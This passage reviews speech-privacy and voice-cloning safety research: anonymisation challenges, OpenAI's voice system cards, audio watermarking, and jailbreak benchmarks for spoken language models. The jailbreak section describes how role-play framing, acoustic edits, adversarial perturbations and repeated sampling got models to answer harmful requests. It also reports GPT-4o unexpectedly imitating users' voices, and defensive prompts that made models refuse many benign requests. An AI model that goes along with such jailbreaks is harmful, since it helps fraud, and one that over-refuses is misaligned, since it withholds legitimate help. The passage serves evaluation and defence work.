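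Data-protection law is one reason to test anonymisers against attackers who know about them. The organisers have cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a motive for the challenges since the first edition, because a recording can reveal a person's identity, health and ethnic origin. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but whether information counts as anonymous depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. An anonymiser that works only against attackers who don't know about it would be hard to defend under that test.

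However, the challenge's measure, the equal error rate, does not fully match the law. European data-protection authorities ask whether someone could single out a person, link their records or infer something about them. An average error rate can stay the same even if a few people remain easy to identify. The organisers cite a 2025 evaluation by Vauquier and colleagues, based on singling out and linking, that found greater remaining risks than the equal error rate suggests.

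Practical differences between the two problems probably mattered as well. A bank can update its spoofing detector after a new attack appears, but a speaker can't take back a recording that others have already copied. An attacker can work on that recording for years, using verifiers that did not exist when the speaker shared it. An informed attacker is also easy to simulate in anonymisation, because teams only have to anonymise a standard training set and run the organisers' script. For an informed attack on a spoofing detector, someone would have to design or optimise new fakes for every entry.

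It may also have mattered that Brij Mohan Lal Srivastava and Emmanuel Vincent, who helped define the graded attackers in 2019, were among the organisers of the first challenge.

### The ISCA interest group

The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) formed a special interest group on Security and Privacy in Speech Communication (SPSC) in 2019. The Lorentz Center's workshop page, *Speech as Personal Identifiable Information*, describes part of the background, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 and admissions by leading companies in 2019 that human operators were analysing recordings from their voice services. The group hoped to get companies and academics to agree on standards and procedures for protecting privacy.

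ISCA's *Security and Privacy in Speech Communication* page lists law, cryptography, interface design and the cognitive sciences among the fields the group wants to work with. Bonastre and colleagues compared ASVspoof and VoicePrivacy for legal and ethics specialists, partly to support this effort.

The group held its first SPSC Symposium online in November 2021. Siegert (2022), in *2nd Call for Papers*, announced the second as a joint event with the VoicePrivacy workshop. The organisers held another joint event in 2024 and planned one for Sydney in 2026. The call for the fifth SPSC Symposium, in 2025, included adversarial robustness and cryptography alongside phonetics and speech perception.

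## Voice cloning and decisions about release

Speech researchers also had to decide whether to release their own software. The programs that generate fake speech for spoofing challenges can help a criminal imitate someone's daughter on the phone. For most of the field's history, researchers gave such programs away.

### Open toolkits and closed models

The first ASVspoof challenge included attacks made with two free toolkits, Festvox and MaryTTS, and the 2019 challenge used voices from the public VCTK recordings. Sharing these tools and recordings let university groups compare methods on the same speech. It carried little risk while copying a voice convincingly took expertise and a lot of clean audio.

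In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that copies a voice from a three-second sample. They warned that people might use it to fool voice identification or impersonate someone, suggested that a detector could be built for its output, and did not release it. In June Meta described Voicebox, which needed only two seconds of speech. Meta said it withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse, but it published the method. It also reported that a classifier could tell Voicebox's speech from real recordings, though outsiders had no way to check this on samples of their own.

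Withholding a model does not prevent others from building similar ones. Independent programmers wrote their own versions of VALL-E from the paper within the year, and the freely available YourTTS predated both announcements. Open models for live conversation followed. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, Kyutai's Moshi appeared in 2024, and Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open-weights model built on it, in January 2026.

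### Voice Engine

OpenAI chose a middle course between releasing its Voice Engine model and keeping it secret. The model takes a text and a 15-second sample of someone's speech. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles that person reading the text. The model doesn't need retraining for a new speaker, so anyone with access to it and a sample of someone's speech can imitate that person's voice.

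OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and demonstrated it to policymakers the following summer, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). In September 2023 the company used the model for ChatGPT's voice mode, and in November it offered developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Millions of people could therefore hear Voice Engine's output before OpenAI announced the model, but they could not supply a recording for it to clone.

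In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), OpenAI said it would preview its voice-cloning model but not release it widely because of the potential for misuse, which it considered especially serious in an election year. A small group of partners could use the model. They had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use. For any wider release, it wanted a check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices, and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

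The preview also gave examples of uses that a complete ban on cloning would prevent. Doctors at Lifespan, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Livox, which makes communication software for people who cannot speak, used the model to offer voices that sound less robotic and stay the same across languages.

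OpenAI also urged banks to phase out voice authentication. If they did, ASVspoof would lose its original purpose, although cloned voices could still fool employees and relatives.

### The GPT-4o system card

GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, processes text, images and sound in one neural network. Unlike Voice Engine, which only reads text aloud, GPT-4o can respond to how a person sounds and vary how it speaks. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published that August, was the first detailed public account of the risks of such a model.

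More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, tried to provoke harmful behaviour between March and June. The first ten worked with early versions of the model, and 65 people tested the final candidates through the iPhone app. OpenAI then turned their findings into repeatable tests. It also converted existing text tests into speech with Voice Engine and scored transcripts of most of the answers. This saved work, but OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic questions might not represent real use, where intonation varies, there is background noise and people talk over each other.

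One new risk was that GPT-4o, on rare occasions during testing, unexpectedly answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Training a model to continue audio does not by itself restrict it to one speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with examples in which the correct answer always used the preset voice, and added a separate classifier that compares the output with that voice as the model speaks. If they don't match, the system cuts off the conversation.

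In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so 4% or 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI does not give the number of recordings or the share that contained a wrong voice, and precision depends heavily on that share. If half of the English test clips were deviations, the classifier would have flagged about 4% of the correct ones. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, it would produce about 42 false alarms for every deviation it caught. OpenAI says that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary.

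The GPT-4o system card treats speaker identification as a privacy risk, since a model that recognises voices could help someone identify a stranger from a recording. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify a speaker unless the words spoken give the answer. The model should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln but should not name a celebrity who is reading a random sentence. It should also refuse questions about a speaker's intelligence or religion, and answer questions about accent cautiously.

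| Desired behaviour | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about personal traits properly | 60% | 84% |

An outside test suggests that the refusals depended on how the request was presented. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) tested the model on speaker verification tasks from two collections. GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other, although both involved deciding whether two recordings came from the same person.

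OpenAI also tested whether a synthetic voice is unusually persuasive, in a study of political opinions with over 3,800 participants. Clips of GPT-4o speaking shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of a person, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects had almost vanished. The study used an openly political message from an unfamiliar voice, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive a fake call from a relative or a president would be.

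The least developed part of the card concerns bad audio. OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour, but gave no figures. It could not have measured the problem using clean questions from Voice Engine.

### What OpenAI tested in 2026

By 2026 several companies offered continuous spoken conversation, including Google with Gemini Live. OpenAI's GPT-Live models, released in July, can listen while they speak and pass harder questions to another model. Most measurements in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) concern what the model says in reply to sensitive requests. One set of tests uses recordings from users who agreed to share them, and another uses synthetic speech designed to probe difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode on some topics. A score of 1 is best.

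| Topic | Older model, real users | GPT-Live-1, real users | Older model, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Using real recordings is an improvement on 2024. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that the older models handled badly, which gives any new model an advantage in the comparison. The drop on emotional reliance was not statistically significant.

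The card has no figures for voice imitation or speaker identification, although OpenAI measured both for GPT-4o in 2024. Testers covered both, as well as childlike voices, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI says the model's behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation complied with its policies by default, but without figures, outsiders can't compare it with the GPT-4o results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for GPT-Live-1.1.

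Meanwhile, OpenAI had started selling the voice cloning it had withheld in 2024. Its guide *Text to speech* describes custom voices, which eligible customers can create from a short sample and a second recording of the speaker reading a consent phrase. When GPT-Live-1 became available to developers in September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still directed anyone who wanted a custom voice to the sales team. According to OpenAI's documentation, voices invented from a written description are open to all developers and need no consent recording, since there is no original speaker to ask.

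Microsoft has a similar consent rule for its personal voice service. The speaker must state their name and the name of the company that will use the synthetic voice. Access is easier at xAI. According to its *Model Capabilities* page, users can create up to 30 custom voices for free in the web console, and only the API for cloning is limited to business customers.

A consent recording proves little unless the company checks that it comes from the same person as the sample. This check is a form of speaker verification and has the same weaknesses. Someone with an open cloning model could use it to try to fake the consent recording, so the company also needs a spoofing detector.

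### How often researchers discussed harm

Companies wrote most of these safety documents. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) reviewed 884 research papers on generating music and speech. About 65% mentioned a possible benefit of the work, and fewer than 10% discussed any possible harm. The few that did raised fraud, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

Researchers may have considered misuse without writing about it, and a standard warning at the end of a paper may change nothing. Still, lack of space doesn't easily explain why papers discuss misuse less often than benefits, since so many found room for the benefits.

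*Not My Voice!* (2024) uses real incidents to classify the harms of speech generators. It groups people by their relation to the system: those whose voices it copies, those who interact with it, those who suffer from its use, and those it excludes. The scheme also includes the motives of the people who build and deploy the system. It covers more than spoofing research usually does. For example, a perfect deepfake detector would not help a voice actor who loses work to a licensed, clearly labelled clone, because the clone deceives nobody.

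The field's formal rules have dealt more with authorship than with whether to publish a cloning model. ISCA's policy for Interspeech bars generative AI tools from being co-authors and from producing a significant part of a manuscript. *VoxWatermark* (2026), a benchmark for detecting audio watermarks, accordingly discloses that its authors used AI to improve their grammar and style. Some researchers have set their own limits on release. The ASVspoof 5 organisers, for example, published the fake speech but restricted the protocols for generating attacks.

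### The New Hampshire calls

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the calls told them to stay home. No voice authentication system was involved, and the victims had no reason to run a detector on an incoming call.

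The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, ordered the company that originated the calls to stop. The FCC had begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, and on 8 February it released its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), which confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The Act already restricted calls with artificial or prerecorded voices.

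*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal after the FCC's ruling if the caller follows the existing rules, which generally require the recipient's consent. The FCC's press release (FCC, 2024) had overstated the ruling by announcing that it made such voices illegal in robocalls. The ruling gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for pursuing callers, but it put no new duty on the developers of cloning software.

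The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Losses from cloned voices are hard to estimate. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2025 that consumers lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, but this total includes every kind of impersonation, much of it by people who did not disguise their voices.

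Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it. Watermarking is the main candidate method, and *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) cites a European Commission study from the same year on the technical options.

### How audio watermarks work

A watermark is a signal that developers deliberately add to generated speech so that a matching detector can find it but listeners don't notice it. An ordinary spoofing detector has to rely on accidental flaws in the fake. Lauri Juvela and the ASVspoof organiser Xin Wang combined watermarking with spoofing detection by training a speech generator together with a spoofing detector, so that the generator learned to make its output easier to detect.

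*SSTMark* (2026) divides watermarks into post-hoc methods, which add the signal to finished audio, and generative methods, which embed it as the model produces the speech. Many speech generators first produce a sequence of tokens, each representing a short piece of sound. In one common generative scheme, a secret key marks half of the possible tokens as favoured, and the generator picks those slightly more often than it otherwise would. The detector converts the audio back into tokens and counts the favoured ones.

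Suppose a clip has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, and unmarked speech would reach it less than once in 50,000 clips. If someone compresses the watermarked clip and half of its tokens change at random, the expected count falls to 115, which unmarked speech would reach about 2% of the time. A detector limited to a 1% false-alarm rate on genuine recordings would miss a clip with that count.

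*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports this kind of probability, called a p-value, for two recent speech generators. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence of a watermark.

| Speech generator | No watermark | Baseline watermark | New watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice3 | 0.19 | 0.034 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Spark-TTS | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At the same 1% false-alarm limit, the baseline would fail on CosyVoice3 even though it works very well on Spark-TTS. A regulator therefore can't approve a watermarking method once and assume it will work on every generator.

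### How well watermarks survive

Results depend on which changes to the audio the researchers test. *MelShield* (2026) reports that its detector recovered over 99% of the hidden message after filtering, resampling and compression, and over 95% after adding noise with a hundredth of the energy of the speech. It did better overall than WavMark, AudioSeal and Timbre, three established post-hoc methods. The test covered typical signal processing changes and used LJSpeech, a collection of recordings of one woman reading aloud.

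Watermarks survive neural processing less well, because a neural codec or vocoder rebuilds a recording to preserve what people can hear, and a good watermark is inaudible by design. *CRAW* (2026) finds that neural codecs, denoisers and vocoders significantly degrade existing watermarks, and describes a substantial gap between benchmark results and real use. Its own method, designed to withstand such processing, hides the signal where listeners are least likely to notice it. This weakens the signal, so the method adds an error-correcting code, extra data that lets the detector reconstruct a message when some of it is lost.

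SSTMark uses speech recognition and text-to-speech to embed a watermark in the meaning of speech rather than in fine acoustic detail. It reports strong average robustness on AudioMarkBench, a public benchmark. Compression that keeps the speech intelligible should preserve much of the watermark.

Phone networks and social media sites routinely make many of these changes to audio, without any hostile intent. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can try several kinds of processing and keep whichever works, without knowing how the watermark was made. As with spoofing detectors, average robustness over a fixed list of changes is a poor guide to how well a watermark withstands such a person.

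Watermarks also depend on the developer's cooperation. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually switch off a watermark that a separate program adds after the speech is generated, and a criminal can choose a generator that never had one. So although a watermark is good evidence that a clip is synthetic, the lack of one is very weak evidence that the clip is real.

### For and against open release

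Researchers who favour open release can point out that detectors have repeatedly failed on generators unlike those in their training data, so the people who build detectors need access to new generators. Keeping a model secret protects the public from that model but leaves everyone less prepared when another developer publishes a similar one.

Training a detector mainly requires a generator's output, which a developer can supply without publishing the model. The 2026 RADAR test included speech from commercial OpenAI and ElevenLabs products. Such products may still limit research, for instance by offering only preset voices when researchers need imitations of particular people. Studying attacks that adapt to a detector also requires much more access than recordings provide.

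The medical argument for open release is strongest for people whom commercial services neglect. A hospital that partners with a company can restore a patient's voice through a restricted service. An open model may be better for someone who speaks a less common language, can't pay, or wants a voice that will still work if the company withdraws its product. Consent rules can also be a problem for people who have already lost their speech, because they can't read out a consent phrase.

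A developer can't recall a published model. Nor can it require consent, block a list of public figures or cut off a fraudster, as it could with a hosted service. Most of the benefits OpenAI described in 2024 came from a service that it controlled.

Withholding a voice cloning model prevents less misuse when people can already download similar ones. When Microsoft withheld VALL-E in early 2023, the model may have been enough of an advance that the decision delayed some misuse. Withholding an ordinary cloning model in 2026 prevents much less, since a criminal can use another. The argument for withholding is now stronger for models with new capabilities, such as imitating a person convincingly throughout a live conversation.

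## Jailbreaks of spoken language models

An attacker has to pass as somebody else to fool a speaker verifier. A spoken language model usually answers whoever talks to it, so a jailbreaker can speak in their own voice. The jailbreak succeeds if the model agrees to help with something it should refuse, such as planning a fraud.

Researchers score jailbreak tests differently from spoofing challenges, in which every recording has a correct label and the organisers only have to count the errors. In a jailbreak test, the model replies with a paragraph of text that must be judged harmful or not. Most studies use another language model as the judge, so their results depend on that model as well as the system under test.

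### Four kinds of attack

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, classify attacks by the part of the system they act on:

- Semantic attacks change the words. The attacker might present a request as fiction or surround it with harmless questions, much as in text.
- Acoustic attacks change the delivery, such as the speaker's accent, emotion or apparent age.
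- Signal attacks alter the recording, either with ordinary audio processing or with optimised perturbations like those used against speech recognition.
- Embedding attacks manipulate the model's internal representation of the speech, which usually requires access to the model's internals.

A developer could transcribe each request and run a text filter on the transcript. This should work against an acoustic attack, because a harmful request contains the same words in any accent. It is less reliable against an optimised perturbation. In a cascade, the filter can check everything the language model receives, but a model that takes audio directly may respond to parts of the signal that never appear in a transcript. Feng and colleagues cite attacks that hide a harmful request inside a harmless recording, which the filter might miss.

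### Why refusals may not carry over from text

The text model inside a spoken language model has often already learned to refuse harmful requests, but it learned this from vectors that represent written words. A spoken request reaches it as different vectors. If the adapter between the audio encoder and the text model maps speech to vectors close to those for the same words in writing, the refusals may carry over. Otherwise the model may be able to answer a harmful spoken request but fail to refuse it.

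In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared written and spoken versions of the same 246 harmful requests on 12 models, without any jailbreak technique. The average attack success rate was 17.0% for text and 21.5% for speech, but the gap varied widely between models.

| Model | How audio enters the model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | continuous vectors | 9.6% | 58.9% |
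| Qwen2-Audio | continuous vectors | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| GLM-4-Voice | discrete tokens | 18.7% | 19.5% |

The researchers also plotted the models' internal states. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when written but a single group when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, they formed separate groups either way.

Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens, combined with training on mixed text and audio, are the most promising route to a safe model. The evidence for this is thin. Qwen2-Audio has an equally small gap between speech and text without discrete tokens. The paper also gives two figures for GLM-4-Voice on the same spoken requests, 19.5% and 26.4%, and the higher one would make its gap nearly eight percentage points. Two other models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, were safer with speech than with text, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to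 poor understanding of speech. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that converting speech to tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep those cues but give an attacker more to manipulate.

### The first tests, in 2024

In *SpeechGuard* (May 2024), Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs adapted adversarial examples to jailbreak spoken language models. They built their own models from public text models and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Fifteen people read out 180 harmful questions, which the researchers saved at two audio qualities to make 360 recordings. They used Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to judge the answers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was both unsafe and relevant, because a model that mishears a question may give an alarming but useless answer.

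White-box perturbations with less than a millionth of the speech's energy jailbroke each model on more than 90% of the recordings it had originally handled safely. Random noise succeeded less than 8% of the time. The attacker's task is easier than Carlini and Wagner's was in 2018, because many different harmful answers count as a success, not just one exact sentence.

Perturbations computed on one of the Amazon models worked on another up to 19.5% of the time, but these models had similar training. On SpeechGPT, which other researchers had built, the perturbations succeeded with 6% to 10% of recordings, while random noise succeeded with 20% to 22%. Although the noise test counted a recording as a success if any of three tries worked, these results give no evidence that the perturbations transferred to an unfamiliar model.

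Peri and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the input as a defence. Noise with about a millionth of the energy of the speech cut the attack success rate to between 3% and 8%. The attack, like Carlini and Wagner's, stopped at the first success, which probably made its perturbations fragile. Peri and colleagues then tested an adaptive attack, which succeeded against the noise less often and needed a more audible perturbation.

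Later that month, outside security researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany tested ChatGPT's voice mode with 30 forbidden questions. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone, and two of them labelled the answers by hand.

| Spoken input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.3% |
| The question with a known text jailbreak | 3.3% |
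| The question within a fictional story | 77.8% |

Jailbreak prompts written for text succeeded less often than asking the question directly. They took 171 seconds on average to read aloud, and the app sometimes mistook a pause for the end of the request and replied before it had received the question. It also refused most of these prompts even when the question was harmless arithmetic, which suggests that it detected the jailbreak prompts themselves.

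The abstract reports that the fictional stories raised the success rate from 3.3% to 77.8%. A fairer baseline is the 23.3% rate for asking the question directly, since an attacker who didn't know the technique could have done that. It is also unclear which system the researchers tested. They describe it as GPT-4o processing audio directly, but OpenAI did not start giving subscribers that version until the end of July 2024. In May, the app was probably still transcribing speech and passing the text to GPT-4o. If so, the study shows that a fictional story could get past the text model's refusals, but provides little evidence about the effect of audio.

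### The 2025 benchmarks

Research on the subject grew quickly in 2025. Besides JALMBench, three other large benchmarks appeared in the first half of the year: *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and AJailBench, which *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced.

| Benchmark | Safety test items | Models | Main interest |
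|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 4,700 questions, plus edited versions | 9 | changes in delivery and sound quality |
| JALMBench | 246 requests, plus versions for eight attacks | 12 | comparing attacks and defences |
| AJailBench | 1,495 jailbreak prompts | 7 | audio edits that preserve the meaning |
| AudioTrust | 600 prompts | 14 | safety alongside privacy, fairness and authentication |

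Cheng and colleagues edited properties of recordings such as volume, speed, pitch, accent and background noise, producing over 150,000 recordings. The effect depended on the model. Background noise raised the attack success rate for SALMONN-13B on explicitly harmful questions from 31.3% to between 54% and 60%, but lowered it for Qwen2-Audio. In Qwen2-Audio's later layers, the internal states for edited recordings moved close to those for the originals, as if the model had learned to ignore the edits. In the smaller SALMONN-7B, they stayed in separate groups.

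An edit can also change the result by making the words unintelligible. Song and colleagues tried to rule this out by transcribing each edited recording and checking that it kept its original meaning. They report that even small edits made leading models considerably less safe, and that none of the seven models was consistently robust. But they built the benchmark from text jailbreaks that had already worked on ChatGPT's models, so the test is demanding and its results can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary jailbreak would succeed.

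Li and colleagues used voices that expressed emotions such as anger and sadness, on the theory that a distressed caller might persuade a model to break its rules. The benchmark also covers the older problem of verifying who is speaking, by testing whether cloned voices and attempts to bypass an identity check fool the models. Open models were generally more vulnerable to these attacks than closed ones, and stricter instructions made models much better at resisting cloned voices. A bank that answers its phones with a spoken language model would have to guard against both impostors and jailbreaks in the same call.

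### One model, several scores

JALMBench and Jailbreak-AudioBench test several of the same models. The table compares the attack success rates they report for spoken requests with no jailbreak technique or audio edits. Jailbreak-AudioBench gives separate figures for explicitly and implicitly harmful questions.

| Model | JALMBench | Jailbreak-AudioBench, explicit | Jailbreak-AudioBench, implicit |
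|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 38.6% | 31.3% | 12.9% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 14.1% | 2.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 14.6% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 16.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Only the top and bottom places in the ranking are the same on both benchmarks. Qwen2-Audio looks safer than VITA-1.5 on one and much less safe on the other. The benchmarks use different questions and define a successful attack differently. In JALMBench, GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 4 or 5 counts as a success. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, an attack succeeds if Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifies the answer as harmful and the answer is more than 50 words long.

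Both teams compared their judge's ratings with human ratings. Peng and colleagues checked 180 answers and found almost perfect agreement, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Safety scores can still depend heavily on the choice of judge. AudioTrust reports scores from two judges, and on financial requests Step-Audio2 received 68.4 out of 100 from GPT-4o and 99.8 from Qwen3.

A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand speech. Li and colleagues warn that open models in their test often failed to recognise the audio, which may have inflated the models' safety scores. SpeechGuard counted an attack as successful only if the answer was relevant, but a model that failed to understand the question was still scored as safe. Benchmarks could address this by also reporting how often each model understands harmless questions spoken in the same voices.

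### Synthetic voices and written questions

All four benchmarks rely mainly on synthetic speech, and most of their questions come from collections written for text models. This is cheap and lets researchers give every model the same input. The voice seems to matter little for questions read aloud. When Peng and colleagues had six PhD students record some of the requests, the average attack success rate was 21.5%, about the same as for synthetic speech.

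British, Indian and Australian accents affected individual models differently, although the average rate for each accent, between 22.1% and 24.5%, was close to that for the standard American voice. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27.2% to about 40% with each of the three accents, while a British accent lowered SALMONN's from 38.6% to 19.1%.

The larger gap is probably between text benchmark questions read aloud, each a single complete, well-formed sentence, and requests made in conversation, where people hesitate, correct themselves and refer to what they said earlier. The benchmarks also mostly score the text of a single reply, so they would miss harm that comes from the model's voice or develops gradually over a conversation.

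### A controlled comparison in 2026

By 2026 researchers had published many attacks and defences, but had tested them on different models with different judges. Feng and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, tested a selection of them under the same conditions. They used ten open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark. The models received only synthetic speech. To judge the answers, the researchers used an open safety model from OpenAI, whose verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators.

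The researchers tried three semantic attacks: an explicit spoken jailbreak, a fictional role-play, and a request buried among harmless tasks. Two other attacks used repeated sampling, one varying the voice and language and the other applying random audio processing. The researchers also tested two defences: VoiceShield, a separate model that screens the audio, and a defensive prompt, which is a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones normally. The table gives the average over the ten models.

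| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Fictional role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Voice and language, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Audio processing, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Average of the six rows** | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
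| **Benign requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The averages include the plain requests, which are not jailbreaks. Without them, the average attack success rate is 28.0% with no defence and 7.7% with the defensive prompt.

With no defence, role-play succeeded 86% of the time on Voxtral-Small, the second-largest model tested, but 5% of the time on Audio Flamingo 3. Qwen3-Omni, the largest, refused every plain harmful request but answered 45% of them in a role-play, so a test with only plain requests would have made it look safe.

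### What twenty tries do to a success rate

The 45.8% success rate for varying the voice and language is the highest in the table, but it isn't comparable with the 37.6% for role-play, which had one try per request. Varying the voice and language, like the other repeated-sampling attacks, had 20 tries per request and counted as successful if any of them worked.

Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

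P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 independent tries has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46. That is enough to produce the reported rate of 45.8%, even though 3% is lower than the 7.1% success rate of a plain request in the standard voice. Real tries are not independent, because some requests succeed in almost any voice and others fail in all of them. The calculation still shows that the reported rate does not mean that an unusual voice makes any single request more dangerous.

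Both repeated-sampling attacks had 20 tries, so they can be compared. Feng and colleagues take the difference as evidence that acoustic variation exposes a serious weakness. But their acoustic attack also translated the requests into nine other languages, and only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, while the audio-processing attack used only English. Some of the difference may therefore come from weaker safety training in other languages, which is also a problem in text.

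Other benchmarks have similar figures. In Jailbreak-AudioBench, GPT-4o-Audio's attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 8.4% (from about 2 to about 22 of 262 questions) when an attack counted as successful if any of 32 edited versions worked. One attack in JALMBench had a 90.4% success rate when success with any of 40 rewordings counted, and another allowed 600 variations of each recording.

Counting an attack as successful if any try works is reasonable when the attacker can keep trying, as anyone can with an open model on their own computer. A company that runs its own service can limit attempts or suspend an account. The acoustic attack with 20 tries is also slower than role-play. Feng and colleagues measured about 75 seconds per request for the acoustic attack and 12 seconds for role-play, including the time to prepare the audio and judge the answers. They consider role-play the more practical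 threat.

### What the defences cost

Feng and colleagues group defences into three families. Guard models screen requests before the main model receives them or check its answers afterwards. Training-free methods change the audio or the model's internal state while it runs, for example by adding noise or pushing the state towards refusal. Training-based methods change the model itself, often by training it on attacks.

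A guard is easy to add because it doesn't change the main model. VoiceShield took only 0.14 seconds per request. It blocked nearly all the explicit jailbreaks but let through more than half of the plain harmful requests that would have succeeded without it, so it may be better at recognising the wording of a jailbreak than harm itself.

A filter on the model's answers can block harmful output without recognising the attack. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 this way and cut the average attack success rate in JALMBench from 53.7% to 35.7%. The rate fell from 21.5% to 0.4% for plain spoken requests, but only from 96.2% to 81.0% for the strongest attack, which used a language model to rewrite each request over up to 30 rounds. The filter had little effect on the models' accuracy on ordinary questions. But it can only check a finished answer, which is a problem for an assistant that starts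 speaking before it has composed the whole reply.

A defensive prompt takes almost no extra computation and did best in both studies, but it also makes models refuse more legitimate requests. In Feng's test, it raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 17.1% to 46.1%, even though it told the models to answer them. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 plain requests were harmful, the prompt would prevent about 7 harmful answers and cause about 2,900 more refusals of harmless requests.

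Real users would probably see fewer refusals than that, because the benign requests in JailbreakBench deliberately touch on sensitive subjects, such as a short story about a character who uses heroin. Peng and colleagues measured the side effects of their defensive prompts with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and the most effective prompt lowered accuracy by 6.3%. Feng's figure is more useful to people whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as novelists and nurses, while Peng's is more useful to someone checking facts.

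The prompt also made some attacks more successful. The success rate of the voice and language attack on the smallest MOSS-Audio model rose from 12% to 22%, and the success rate of requests buried among harmless tasks on Voxtral-Small rose from 39% to 50%. Each test used 100 requests, so some of this could be chance, but developers can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will help another.

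Training-based defences need more data and computing power, and Feng and colleagues did not test any. They also ran no white-box attacks and designed no attacks specifically for either defence. They did run repeated-sampling attacks against the defended systems, but these could only find a gap by chance, without using knowledge of how the defence works. Luo and colleagues conclude that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences.

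### Assistants that can act

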